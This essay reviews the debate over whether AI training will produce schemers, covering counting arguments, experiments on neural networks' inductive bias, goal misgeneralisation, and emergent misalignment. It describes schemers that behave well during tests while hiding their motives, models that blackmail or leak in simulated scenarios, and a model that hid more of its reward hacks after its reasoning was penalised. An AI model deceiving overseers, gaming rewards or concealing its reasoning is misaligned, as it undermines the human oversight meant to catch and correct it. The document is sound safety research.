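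Only one of the remaining tables is addition. If we picked a table at random, we would expect it to get about 5,000 of the other 100 million or so problems right, or one in every 19,999. Belrose and Pope found that the share of tables with more than half of these answers right was too small for their software to compute. Using logarithms, it comes to roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet the networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen. The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem counts tables in the same way, here with $n$ = 100 million, $k$ = 19,999 and $m$ = 992.

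The count also implies that larger networks should do worse on new problems, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually do better. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They deliberately trained networks to fit one set of examples and fail on another, and these networks scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalise, so ordinary training somehow avoids bad solutions that lie nearby.

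Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference. They say coins and dice obey the principle only because people make them that way, so they are no evidence that it holds in general. They reject the hazy counting argument for the same reason, noting that one could equally argue that networks will overfit because there are lots of ways to do so.

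Alex Turner, whose theorems about most reward functions also count possibilities, made a similar criticism in March 2024. He objected to any inference from "most functions have this property" to "training will find a function with this property", and thought it gave almost no evidence about scheming. He limited his conclusion to models that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback, and did not extend it to models that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. Carlsmith's estimate is about models that pursue goals over long tasks, so Turner's criticism removes one argument for that estimate but does not show that it is too high.

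### Whether goals are basic enough to count

Someone could accept what the addition example shows about functions and still want to count goals. If an AI has an inner goal that explains its behaviour, Huemer's principle assigns equal weights to goals, so counting behaviours is irrelevant. Carlsmith had noticed that people often discuss schemers as if a model had a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it.

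Belrose and Pope deny that training is likely to produce such a slot, partly because machinery that could pursue any goal would have to keep track of a great deal that is irrelevant to the training tasks. They expect a network to learn many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and they regard a goal as a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. Behaviour would then explain goals, so even Huemer's principle, which they don't accept, wouldn't allow equal weights on goals.

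They also argue that an explicit inner goal may not describe what a system does. For example, a hospital might have a language model propose many plans for an operation and a classifier, trained on past cases, pick the one least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough proposals, the chosen plan would exploit some error in the classifier. It might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't be a plot to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

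This is convincing for a classifier that has only learned what risky plans used to look like, but less so for an AI that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses between them. Carlsmith replied that his goal of going to New York explains why he buys a flight there. If future AIs plan as people do, their goals will explain their behaviour in the same way. In the comments, Belrose answered that she and Pope "did not intend to deny" that goals will describe some AIs well. She also called the discussion of goals a fallback, because if the principle of indifference is invalid, counting fails whatever goals are. The dispute about goals therefore matters mainly to people who want to keep some form of the principle.

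Belrose and Pope use a puzzle about frogs to argue that the exact content of a goal is unimportant. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had claimed that natural selection can't make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because a frog with either aim catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that AI training has the same, fairly easy task.

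The frogs seem to me a poor example for optimists, because a frog that snaps at black dots does well in a pond but not in a laboratory where somebody flicks pellets past it. One commenter made a similar point about people, many of whom now choose to have few children or none. Even if goals are just summaries of behaviour, the worry about scheming therefore remains, as a question about how an AI will behave in situations that training didn't cover, such as a real opportunity to take power.

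### Counting programs or weights instead

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a counting argument for scheming before Carlsmith, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He illustrated the mistake with a set of points along a straight line. A great many *programs* compute the line, because a short program leaves room for junk, as with the megabyte files, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and endless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

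His point also holds for addition. Suppose an adding program takes 1,000 bits in a self-delimiting language, so that about $2^{-1{,}000}$ of all files add. Storing the 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, so programs that memorise them make up at most about $2^{-14{,}200}$ of all files. Equal weight on programs therefore makes adding about $2^{13{,}000}$ times as likely as memorising. Someone who counts programs can predict that networks will generalise and still believe that most capable programs would scheme.

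The same calculation is less reassuring about small exceptions. A program that adds correctly unless the first number is 7,777 might need only 30 more bits than one that always adds. A set of 992 random training examples has a 91% chance of including no problem that starts with 7,777, so it would probably not reveal the difference. The program with the exception is about a billion times less likely than plain addition, but that factor is tiny compared with the odds against memorising. "Behave well unless there is a safe chance to seize power" resembles an exception of this kind. The number of extra bits it would need depends on what the AI can already do, and nobody has worked that out.

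Belrose rejected the comparison with programs. She said she didn't have Solomonoff's prior in mind when she called networks biased towards simple functions, and she would be "shocked" if the bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time people have already fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths.

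Hubinger answered that he had used programs only to expose the error. He was happy to count settings of the weights instead, but said that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do this effectively. Turner asked how Hubinger had then arrived at his earlier argument. In a talk, Hubinger had compared three kinds of model to Christ, Martin Luther and Pascal. The first simply has the intended goals. The second looks them up, as Luther followed the Bible. The third is a schemer, which behaves well because it fears punishment. He said that there was essentially one Christ, that there were more Luthers, and that there were still more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

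Hubinger's argument doesn't work as a count of weights, because many settings of the weights make a network do exactly the same thing. If a layer has ten interchangeable units, we can reorder them in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways without changing any output, so the aligned model he calls "Christ" would correspond to millions of settings. Hubinger said that he had only been explaining the idea at a high level. That is a fair reply, but if nobody can yet count weights, his argument gives no figure for the share of schemers. Turner thought that any repaired version would need to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is far harder than counting functions.

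Belrose also pointed out that before training, developers set a network's weights at random from a distribution that they choose and know. Using that distribution doesn't require the principle of indifference, so she wouldn't call the result a counting argument. Training then changes the weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much they can infer about the trained network from the starting distribution.

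### Whether success at addition is evidence about scheming

In reply to the essay, Carlsmith said it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial probability before the evidence came in. Many researchers did expect it, and a well-known 2006 textbook illustrated the danger with curves that pass through every data point and swing wildly in between. Nobody could have learned from the paradoxes of indifference that networks would generalise.

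Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob to argue that the failure of one such estimate needn't undermine the next. Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he went golfing. Counting venues would have led us to expect him to go to the cinema, but Carlsmith doubted that this mistake should much change our view of where Bob ate.

We can check this with Bayes' rule. Suppose we think it equally likely that Bob picks venues at random or that he first picks one of the three types of venue, each with equal probability. The chance that he ate Chinese is then 62%. The chance of golf is 9% if he picks venues at random and 33% if he picks by type, so learning about the golf lowers the chance that he ate Chinese to 46%. Carlsmith is right that a single outing shouldn't change our view completely. After ten outings like the golf trip, though, we would be almost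 certain that Bob doesn't pick venues at random, and the chance that he ate Chinese would be close to 33%.

A single network that learns to add is enough to make us give up equal weight on tables, because equal weight makes its success so improbable. This leaves us roughly where Carlsmith started, with several classes of model and no knowledge of which one training favours. To get further, we would need to know whether the feature of training that favours adding over memorising also favours honesty over scheming.

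Carlsmith asked his critics to name that feature. If training favours simple functions, schemers might benefit. If it favours models that behave similarly in training and afterwards, a schemer may still qualify, because it pursues the same goal throughout. Belrose and Pope had briefly suggested some answers. One was that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning in scheming hard to learn. Another was that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices that it could escape.

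These are the right kind of reasons, since they concern how networks learn, but neither seems strong. A model that reasons in writing can take many steps even if its network is shallow. Models also often have to respond sharply to small differences, such as a single word that reverses the meaning of a request.

Carlsmith also asked what should replace equal probabilities where they seem natural. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give any particular resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. But the people in this debate disagree about whether to count goals, functions, programs or weights, while there is no such dispute about how to count residents.

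Another commenter objected that networks generalise today because people worked hard to make them do so. Early networks presumably did overfit until researchers found ways to avoid it, so by analogy we should expect some scheming until researchers learn how to prevent it. This objection may understate how readily networks generalise, since Goldstein's team had to add a special penalty to make theirs fail to do so. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on examples they held back, but Carlsmith points out that schemers would deliberately behave well on tests meant to reveal their motives. The trial and error that worked for overfitting might therefore not work for scheming.

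### What counting adds once simplicity is taken into account

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay took up the argument again after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. One reader accepted that simpler goals should be more likely and asked what counting then added. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. We learn little from counting wrong answers when some answers are much more probable than others.

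Steven Byrnes, who had also commented on Cooper's post, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. We can list possible goals and see that entries like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber the single entry "the goal is helpfulness". Or we can observe that "the goal is" takes fewer characters than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "is", whatever comes next in the computer's memory becomes the goal. A program with a random goal is therefore simpler than a helpful one, and it would also do well in training if it were clever enough to scheme.

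This connects the arguments ingeniously, but it again assumes the goal slot that Belrose and Pope thought training was unlikely to produce. It also leaves out the period before a model is clever enough to scheme. As Carlsmith notes, until a model understands its situation, training penalises a schemer-like goal whenever pursuing it lowers the score. A random goal would have to survive that period or appear after it.

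Byrnes similarly limited his claim to a powerful AI that could already deceive people, and he agreed that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if other reasons rule out scheming. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The reader said he had been assuming, without saying so, that training favours programs that run quickly.

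A third participant argued that most of the solutions that do well in training won't generalise as we want, on any reasonable way of weighting them. The reader replied that this argument would also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and chatbots that follow instructions in other languages after learning to follow them in English. He mentioned an experiment much like the one with the mouse and the cheese, in which an agent trained on video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to run to that end rather than to collect the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins, though it could have learned some bizarre rule that also fitted those levels.

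Such successes are good evidence against a general claim that training never produces what people want. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because the agent in the video game couldn't have understood that anyone was training it. The 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that counting gives some evidence, and says this is perhaps where it differs from Belrose and Pope.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". The addition example doesn't justify so low a figure. It refutes giving every function equal weight, an assumption that would also have ruled out almost every success of machine learning, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a schemer. Some reasons to consider scheming also don't involve counting. Hubinger pointed out that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent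 their motives when other people are selecting among them.

The 0.1% estimate and Carlsmith's 25% estimate don't measure quite the same thing, since his assumes that training has already produced a model with goals and an understanding of its situation. Someone who doubts that training will do so could accept his figure and still expect little scheming. For a model that meets his conditions, going from 25% to 0.1% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333, or a little over eight bits. Anyone who gives up the hazy counting argument should probably go below 25%, but how far depends on which solutions training actually favours.

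## Measuring which solutions training favours

For small networks, researchers can measure which solutions training favours. An untrained network really is a random draw, from a distribution of weights that its developers chose. If we repeat the draw many times and record the function $f$ that each network computes, the frequencies give us a prior $P(f)$. If we then discard every network that gets any of the training data $S$ wrong, each function that remains has probability

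$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the share of draws that fit the data. For the threshold unit we could work this out by integration, but for larger networks researchers have to sample.

The last step is to train the network from many random starting points and count how often it ends up computing each function. If these frequencies match $P(f \mid S)$, the random weights already contained the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If they don't match, the training method has added its own bias.

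### Random weights and simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, conceivable functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights. If all the functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and the $r$-th most common had a probability of about

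$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the thousandth most common about 1 in 89,000. Valle Pérez and his coauthors estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about the first ten of those orders, so the rest of the estimate assumes that the pattern continues.

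The common functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating the same patterns. The results were almost the same whether they drew the weights from a uniform or a normal distribution, and however widely they spread them.

### Random draws compared with training

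This bias would hardly matter if training replaced it with another. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two biases. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after looking at a few examples at a time. In the main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers trained it a million times on 10,000 images, from different random weights, and stopped each run once the network got every training image right. They identified the function each run had learned by its answers to 100 new images. There are $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, and if all were equally likely, the chance of three errors or fewer would be about one in $10^{25}$.

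Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is not feasible, so Mingard and his coauthors sampled from a Gaussian process instead, a mathematical model that describes random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide. A million draws from it had an average error of 1.61% on the new images, against 1.88% for the trained networks. The same few dozen sets of answers made up 90% of the results under both methods. The sets of answers that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs.

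The match was also good for other kinds of network, including one that classified film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent. The researchers concluded that networks generalise mainly because of how weights map to functions, and that the training method has only second-order effects. The evidence is strong for functions that come up often. But a function with a probability of one in a billion would probably not appear in a million runs, so they could only conjecture that training produces very inaccurate functions as rarely as the random draws do.

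In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a "guess-and-check" method, which draws a network's weights uniformly at random until the network gets every training example right. This is practical only with very little data, because if a guess had a 1/2 chance of being right on each example, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion attempts. In these small tests, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

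In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues got the same result with a different measure of training error, but not when they replaced the network with one they had designed to have no bias towards simple functions. They accept that bad networks can fit the data, and explain the result by saying random draws of ordinary weights are unlikely to find them.

Other results have been mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Peleg and Hein in which guessed networks did worse than trained ones on up to 32 examples. Peleg and Hein attributed Chiang's result to how his team set up the comparison. But in 2026 Yang and colleagues, using larger datasets and a technique from molecular physics, found that typical networks with low training error often generalised at least as well as trained ones.

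Pakman and his coauthors suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They took networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the possible weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their program flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The more it has to steer away from a combination, the more common that combination must be. The longest run took 645 hours.

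The table gives the results for their simplest network, which sorted images into ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Images | Training examples | Accuracy of a typical random network that fits them | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
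| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. The exceptions include a deeper network, for which the advantage on digits rose from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600.

The conclusion also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points rather than by number of errors. With 30 examples, the typical random network in the table made 1.7 times as many errors on digits as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So random weights that fit the data do far better than guessing, but in these networks gradient descent does considerably better still.

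### Small networks inside large ones

A uniform prior over a network's weights can favour good solutions because a huge number of weight settings make a large network compute the same function as a small one. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* to prove that random networks that fit the training data can generalise.

Here is a rough version of the argument. Suppose a network has $D$ layers of $W$ units each, which makes about $W^2D$ weights, and each weight can take $q$ values, including zero. Suppose also that a smaller network with only $w$ units in each layer would answer every question correctly. We can build the small network into the large one by choosing $w$ units in each layer and making them ignore all the others. This fixes about $wW$ weights per layer, and the rest can be anything at all. The share of settings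 that give the right answers is therefore at least about

$$q^{-wWD}.$$

A bad network, which gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more of new questions wrong, fits $n$ random training examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Among the settings that fit the data, we can therefore expect the ratio of bad ones to good ones to be at most about

$$e^{-\varepsilon n}\, q^{wWD},$$

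and this becomes tiny once $n$ is well above $wWD \ln q / \varepsilon$.

For example, take a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, whose weights can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose that 10 units per layer would be enough to give the right answers. We then need somewhat more than 1.1 million examples to make error rates above 10% unlikely. If only one setting of all ten million weights gave the right answers, we would need 110 million examples by the same reasoning.

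The proof by Buzaglo and colleagues assumed that weights take only certain values and that the training data contain no mistakes. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to deep networks with continuous weights, and to data in which some answers are wrong. They describe picking uniformly among all the weights that fit the data as the "dumbest possible" way to learn, and prove that it still generalises if a small enough network explains the data.

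Wrong answers weaken the guarantee quickly, though, because the bound on the error rate grows roughly in proportion to the network's width times the fraction of wrong answers. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is uninformative unless well under one answer in a thousand is wrong. The real error rate could be much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Whether a uniform prior implies that networks can learn depends on what it is uniform over. Giving every function equal probability makes learning impossible, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, and led to the false prediction that networks can't learn to add. If we had instead given equal probability to every setting of a network's weights, we would have expected networks to generalise, provided that a small network could do the task.

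### Networks that fit the data and still fail

According to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the networks that Goldstein's team trained to fail scored below 53% on new examples, where chance was 50%, while ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5%. One explanation is that the bad solutions take up less of the space of weights, so ordinary training misses them.

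Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely randomly drawn weights are to fall in the region around a trained network's weights where its behaviour stays nearly the same. They call this probability the network's local volume. (Belrose also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments.) To estimate it, they move away from the trained weights in random directions and measure how far they can go before the behaviour changes by more than a small threshold. Most of the volume can lie along a few directions in which the region extends very far, and random directions usually miss these, so simple estimates are too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose developed a correction that reduces this error.

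For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The chance of one in $10^{30}$ that we used for acceptable minds is far larger, yet Pythia's developers produced the model with an ordinary training run. It is more useful to compare Pythia's volume with the volumes of other networks that fit the same data.

To make that comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the usual way and a second with a penalty that made it do badly on new images, as Goldstein's team had done. The second network ended up with the smaller volume, as they had predicted, but its volume was larger for much of training. They call their results "broadly consistent" with the idea that training tends to end in the larger regions, but say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

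A later experiment by EleutherAI, the research group where both of them worked, was less encouraging. *Neural Redshift* had found that untrained networks with larger weights or more layers compute more complex functions, so the researchers expected such networks to have smaller volumes, but they didn't find this. When they trained networks on a simple arithmetic task, the volumes also didn't predict which ones would learn it well. Local volume can apparently identify a network trained to fail, but it doesn't reliably predict what a network will learn.

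### A bias that engineers can change

If bias towards simple functions makes networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on functions with seven inputs, like those Valle Pérez had studied. (Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations.) They used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. A network of these units becomes chaotic if its initial weights are large enough, meaning that small differences between inputs can lead to unrelated outputs. The researchers could therefore weaken the bias by increasing only the standard deviation of the initial weights.

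With a standard deviation of 1, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves a function's probability. But it also roughly doubles the number of functions, so if $K$ is the complexity in bits, the total probability of all functions with that complexity is about

$$2^{K} \times 2^{-K} = 1,$$

up to a constant. A random network of this kind is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity, simple or not. If every function had equal weight, nearly all random networks would compute complex ones.

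With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by even more, so a random network nearly always computes a complex one. Dingle and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. Gradient descent fitted the training data perfectly for both kinds, but when the correct function was simple, the networks that started with larger weights made many more mistakes on the test. When the function was very complex, both kinds did badly. For comparison, a learner that picked at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

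An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), includes a similar test on images of digits and on colour photographs. Accuracy on new images again fell with larger initial weights, and it also fell with more layers. But with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, the scale of the weights hardly affects the bias.

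Whether random weights favour good solutions therefore depends on the type of unit, the number of layers and the scale of the initial weights. Engineers choose all of these and can measure the effects. A uniform prior over network weights gives useful predictions when those choices are good, so its success depends on the design of particular networks and doesn't justify the principle of indifference.

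### Whether acceptable goals are the simple ones

Most of these experiments measured how accurately small networks classify new examples of the kind they had trained on, and none measured goals. To apply the results to scheming, we would need to know whether acceptable goals are simple in the relevant sense and whether a system that looks accurate could still have unacceptable ones.

"Simple" has a narrower meaning in this research than it may seem to. One commenter on *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, an online discussion of the research, objects that it is "extremely misleading" to describe the bias in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, because the studies measure only some ways of compressing a function. A Lempel-Ziv program compresses the first million decimals of pi no better than random digits, although a short program can print them. So even if Bostrom was right that pi makes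 a simpler goal than human welfare, it wouldn't follow that networks are biased towards it. We also can't assume that they are biased towards helpfulness just because "be helpful" is a short phrase in English. The 2023 paper by Mingard and his coauthors adds that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from inductive biases well beyond simplicity.

A bias towards simplicity can also be harmful. According to *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, a simple solution to a hard problem is likely to rely on superficial features that work in training and fail elsewhere. The mouse that headed for the corner of its maze had learned such a solution. Similarly, "say what people want to hear" may be simpler to learn than "find out what is true and say it", although honesty may be simpler because it needs no cover story. The experiments on random weights don't show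 which is simpler.

High accuracy doesn't rule out rare exceptions, because they barely affect it. Mingard's team counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers to 100 images, however they behaved on other inputs. In the example of a small network inside a large one, we needed about 1.1 million examples to make error rates above 10% unlikely, and we would need about 110 billion to do the same for error rates above one in a million. Even then, such error rates would be unlikely only in situations like those in the training data.

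The closest thing to a direct test is another experiment by EleutherAI, which tested models that researchers had deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. The team thought that small random changes to the weights might more easily disturb a model that was strategising deeply, which would give it a smaller local volume. But the misaligned models changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones, and local volume was a mediocre way to tell them apart. Random changes to the models' internal signals, instead of their weights, distinguished them well.

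This is weak evidence about scheming that might arise on its own, since people had trained these models to misbehave. The volume estimates also have problems, so the aligned and misaligned models could differ in true volume. Still, EleutherAI had no plans to take the method further after these results, though Scherlis and Belrose had hoped it might eventually help detect scheming.

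## How far trained systems match their developers' aims

The aim-and-hit model requires a value for $h$, the probability that developers get the goals they aim for, and some idea of which goals result when they fail. Nobody can observe either for an AI that doesn't exist yet, but people have trained many systems for stated purposes and checked how they behaved. These checks covered behaviour rather than goals, and none of the systems could have seized power, so the results are only indirect evidence about $h$.

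### The coin game

The best-known example of a trained system missing its developers' aim is the agent that ran to the end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin, mentioned in the dispute over schemers. In the game, CoinRun, the player must dodge monsters and other obstacles, and only the coin earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right. They classed the result as goal misgeneralisation because the agent still played new levels competently but pursued the wrong goal.

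An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Stuart Armstrong, who had defended the orthogonality thesis, later repeated the experiment with Maranhão and other colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023). Their trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of new levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved right. They thought the agent's small advantage probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters. Training that rewarded only collecting coins had apparently not taught the agent to look for them.

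This mismatch was fairly easy to correct. Langosco's team found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference, and that doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues put the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. It could have earned just as much reward in training by learning to search only the rightmost fifth.

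Armstrong and colleagues used even less information. Their method compared the training levels with 50 new ones, for which it received no rewards, and proposed two possible goals of the training, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person then had only to pick one. After more training towards the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. One answer was enough only because the method had already found the right two goals.

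These failures were far from random. Langosco's agents behaved the same way whichever random weights they started from. In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape. Someone who assumed the agent was equally likely to adopt any goal possible in the game would not have predicted this.

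The CoinRun agent's goal is harder to identify. The agent has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of a level, it kept running right in all 114 cases, although its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. The component that chooses actions had apparently learned "go right", the one that estimates reward had learned "go to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". This makes Belrose and Pope's doubts about a single goal slot look reasonable here.

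### Starting from human writing

The CoinRun agent began with random weights and was trained only on the game. Language models are first trained to predict human writing, a stage called pretraining, which takes them far from a random mind. A program that picks 13 characters at random from 26 letters and a space will write "yes of course" about once in $4 \times 10^{18}$ attempts. A pretrained model often writes such phrases because they are common in human writing.

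Pretraining doesn't give a model acceptable goals, since human writing is full of deceit, but it does change what we should expect from a model without further training. We should base that expectation on the kinds of character that appear in human writing, including fictional machines, rather than on the space of possible programs.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. The researchers trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI systems. Ordinary writing about AI made the models more likely to misbehave when the researchers told them they were AI assistants. Models trained on more text about well-behaved AIs behaved better, and the difference persisted after the kind of further training companies use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

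If a model's goals were a random draw, the stories about AI in its training data wouldn't affect them. The experiment suggests that developers can shift the starting point on purpose or by accident, since most writing about AI was never meant as an example for an AI to follow.

### Training towards a written aim

Many developers write a document, often called a model specification, that describes how they want a model to behave, and train the pretrained model to follow it. This makes it easier to identify where its behavior departs from their aims, because those aims are written down before anyone tests the model.

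*SIGMA* (2026) reports a clear success with this approach. The researchers tested a model in simulated scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death. They compared their method with constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, two older methods that also use written principles. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in each scenario, except for the last row, which scores how far the model carried out harmful tasks that a user requested.

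| | Before | Constitutional AI | Deliberative alignment | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 92.3% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| Leaking | 73.3% | 40.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Murder | 71.7% | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of the three | 79.1% | 35.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Score on harmful tasks | 22.6 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 14.8 |

With SIGMA, the model behaved acceptably in about 96% of these scenarios, up from about 21%. It also remained useful, since its score on harmless tasks stayed at about 77. A random draw from possible goals would not produce an improvement like this, and such results should raise our estimate of $h$.

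The table also shows that $h$ varies with the behaviour tested. Deliberative alignment almost eliminated leaking and murder but left blackmail at 30%, so a developer who had checked only for leaking would have been far too optimistic. SIGMA reduced the score on harmful tasks much less than it reduced misbehaviour in the scenarios, and the margins of error for that score before and after training overlap.

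### Bad advice that spreads

Training can also change much more than developers intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they had fine-tuned a language model (trained the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples) to write insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is now known as emergent misalignment.

Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment after many kinds of narrow training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, each trained to give bad advice on a single subject. The models answered 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The model trained on medicine gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5% and the one trained on sports 27.3%.

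The three models also went wrong in similar ways. The researchers paired misaligned answers written by the medical model with acceptable answers to the same questions, and checked whether fine-tuning had made each misaligned answer more probable relative to the acceptable one. It had in nine of the ten validation pairs for each model, including the models trained on finance and sports. If narrow training had moved each model to a random point in the space of possible characters, there would be no reason for the finance model to move towards the medical model's bad answers.

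*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal signals before the fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions it would later answer badly. These failures therefore follow a pattern that researchers can partly foresee.

The reported rates of misalignment are less reliable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies use the small set of questions from the original paper, and that the results depend on those questions, on who or what judges the answers, and on the judge's cutoff for misalignment. Some answers may also count as misaligned only because fine-tuning made the model less capable. They tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different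 ways.

The earlier calculation assumed that an AI's goals had to be right in 100 separate respects, with independent errors. The emergent misalignment experiments are evidence that the errors are not independent, because teaching a model one bad habit gave it others. Good habits might spread in the same way, which could help developers, but a single bad set of examples can also do a lot of damage.

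### A penalty that changed the wording

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score through an unintended shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. By the end of the run, the model was using 61% less language about hacking.

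The model described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was still reward hacking at the end of training. The share of its hacks that it did not disclose rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, and the features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

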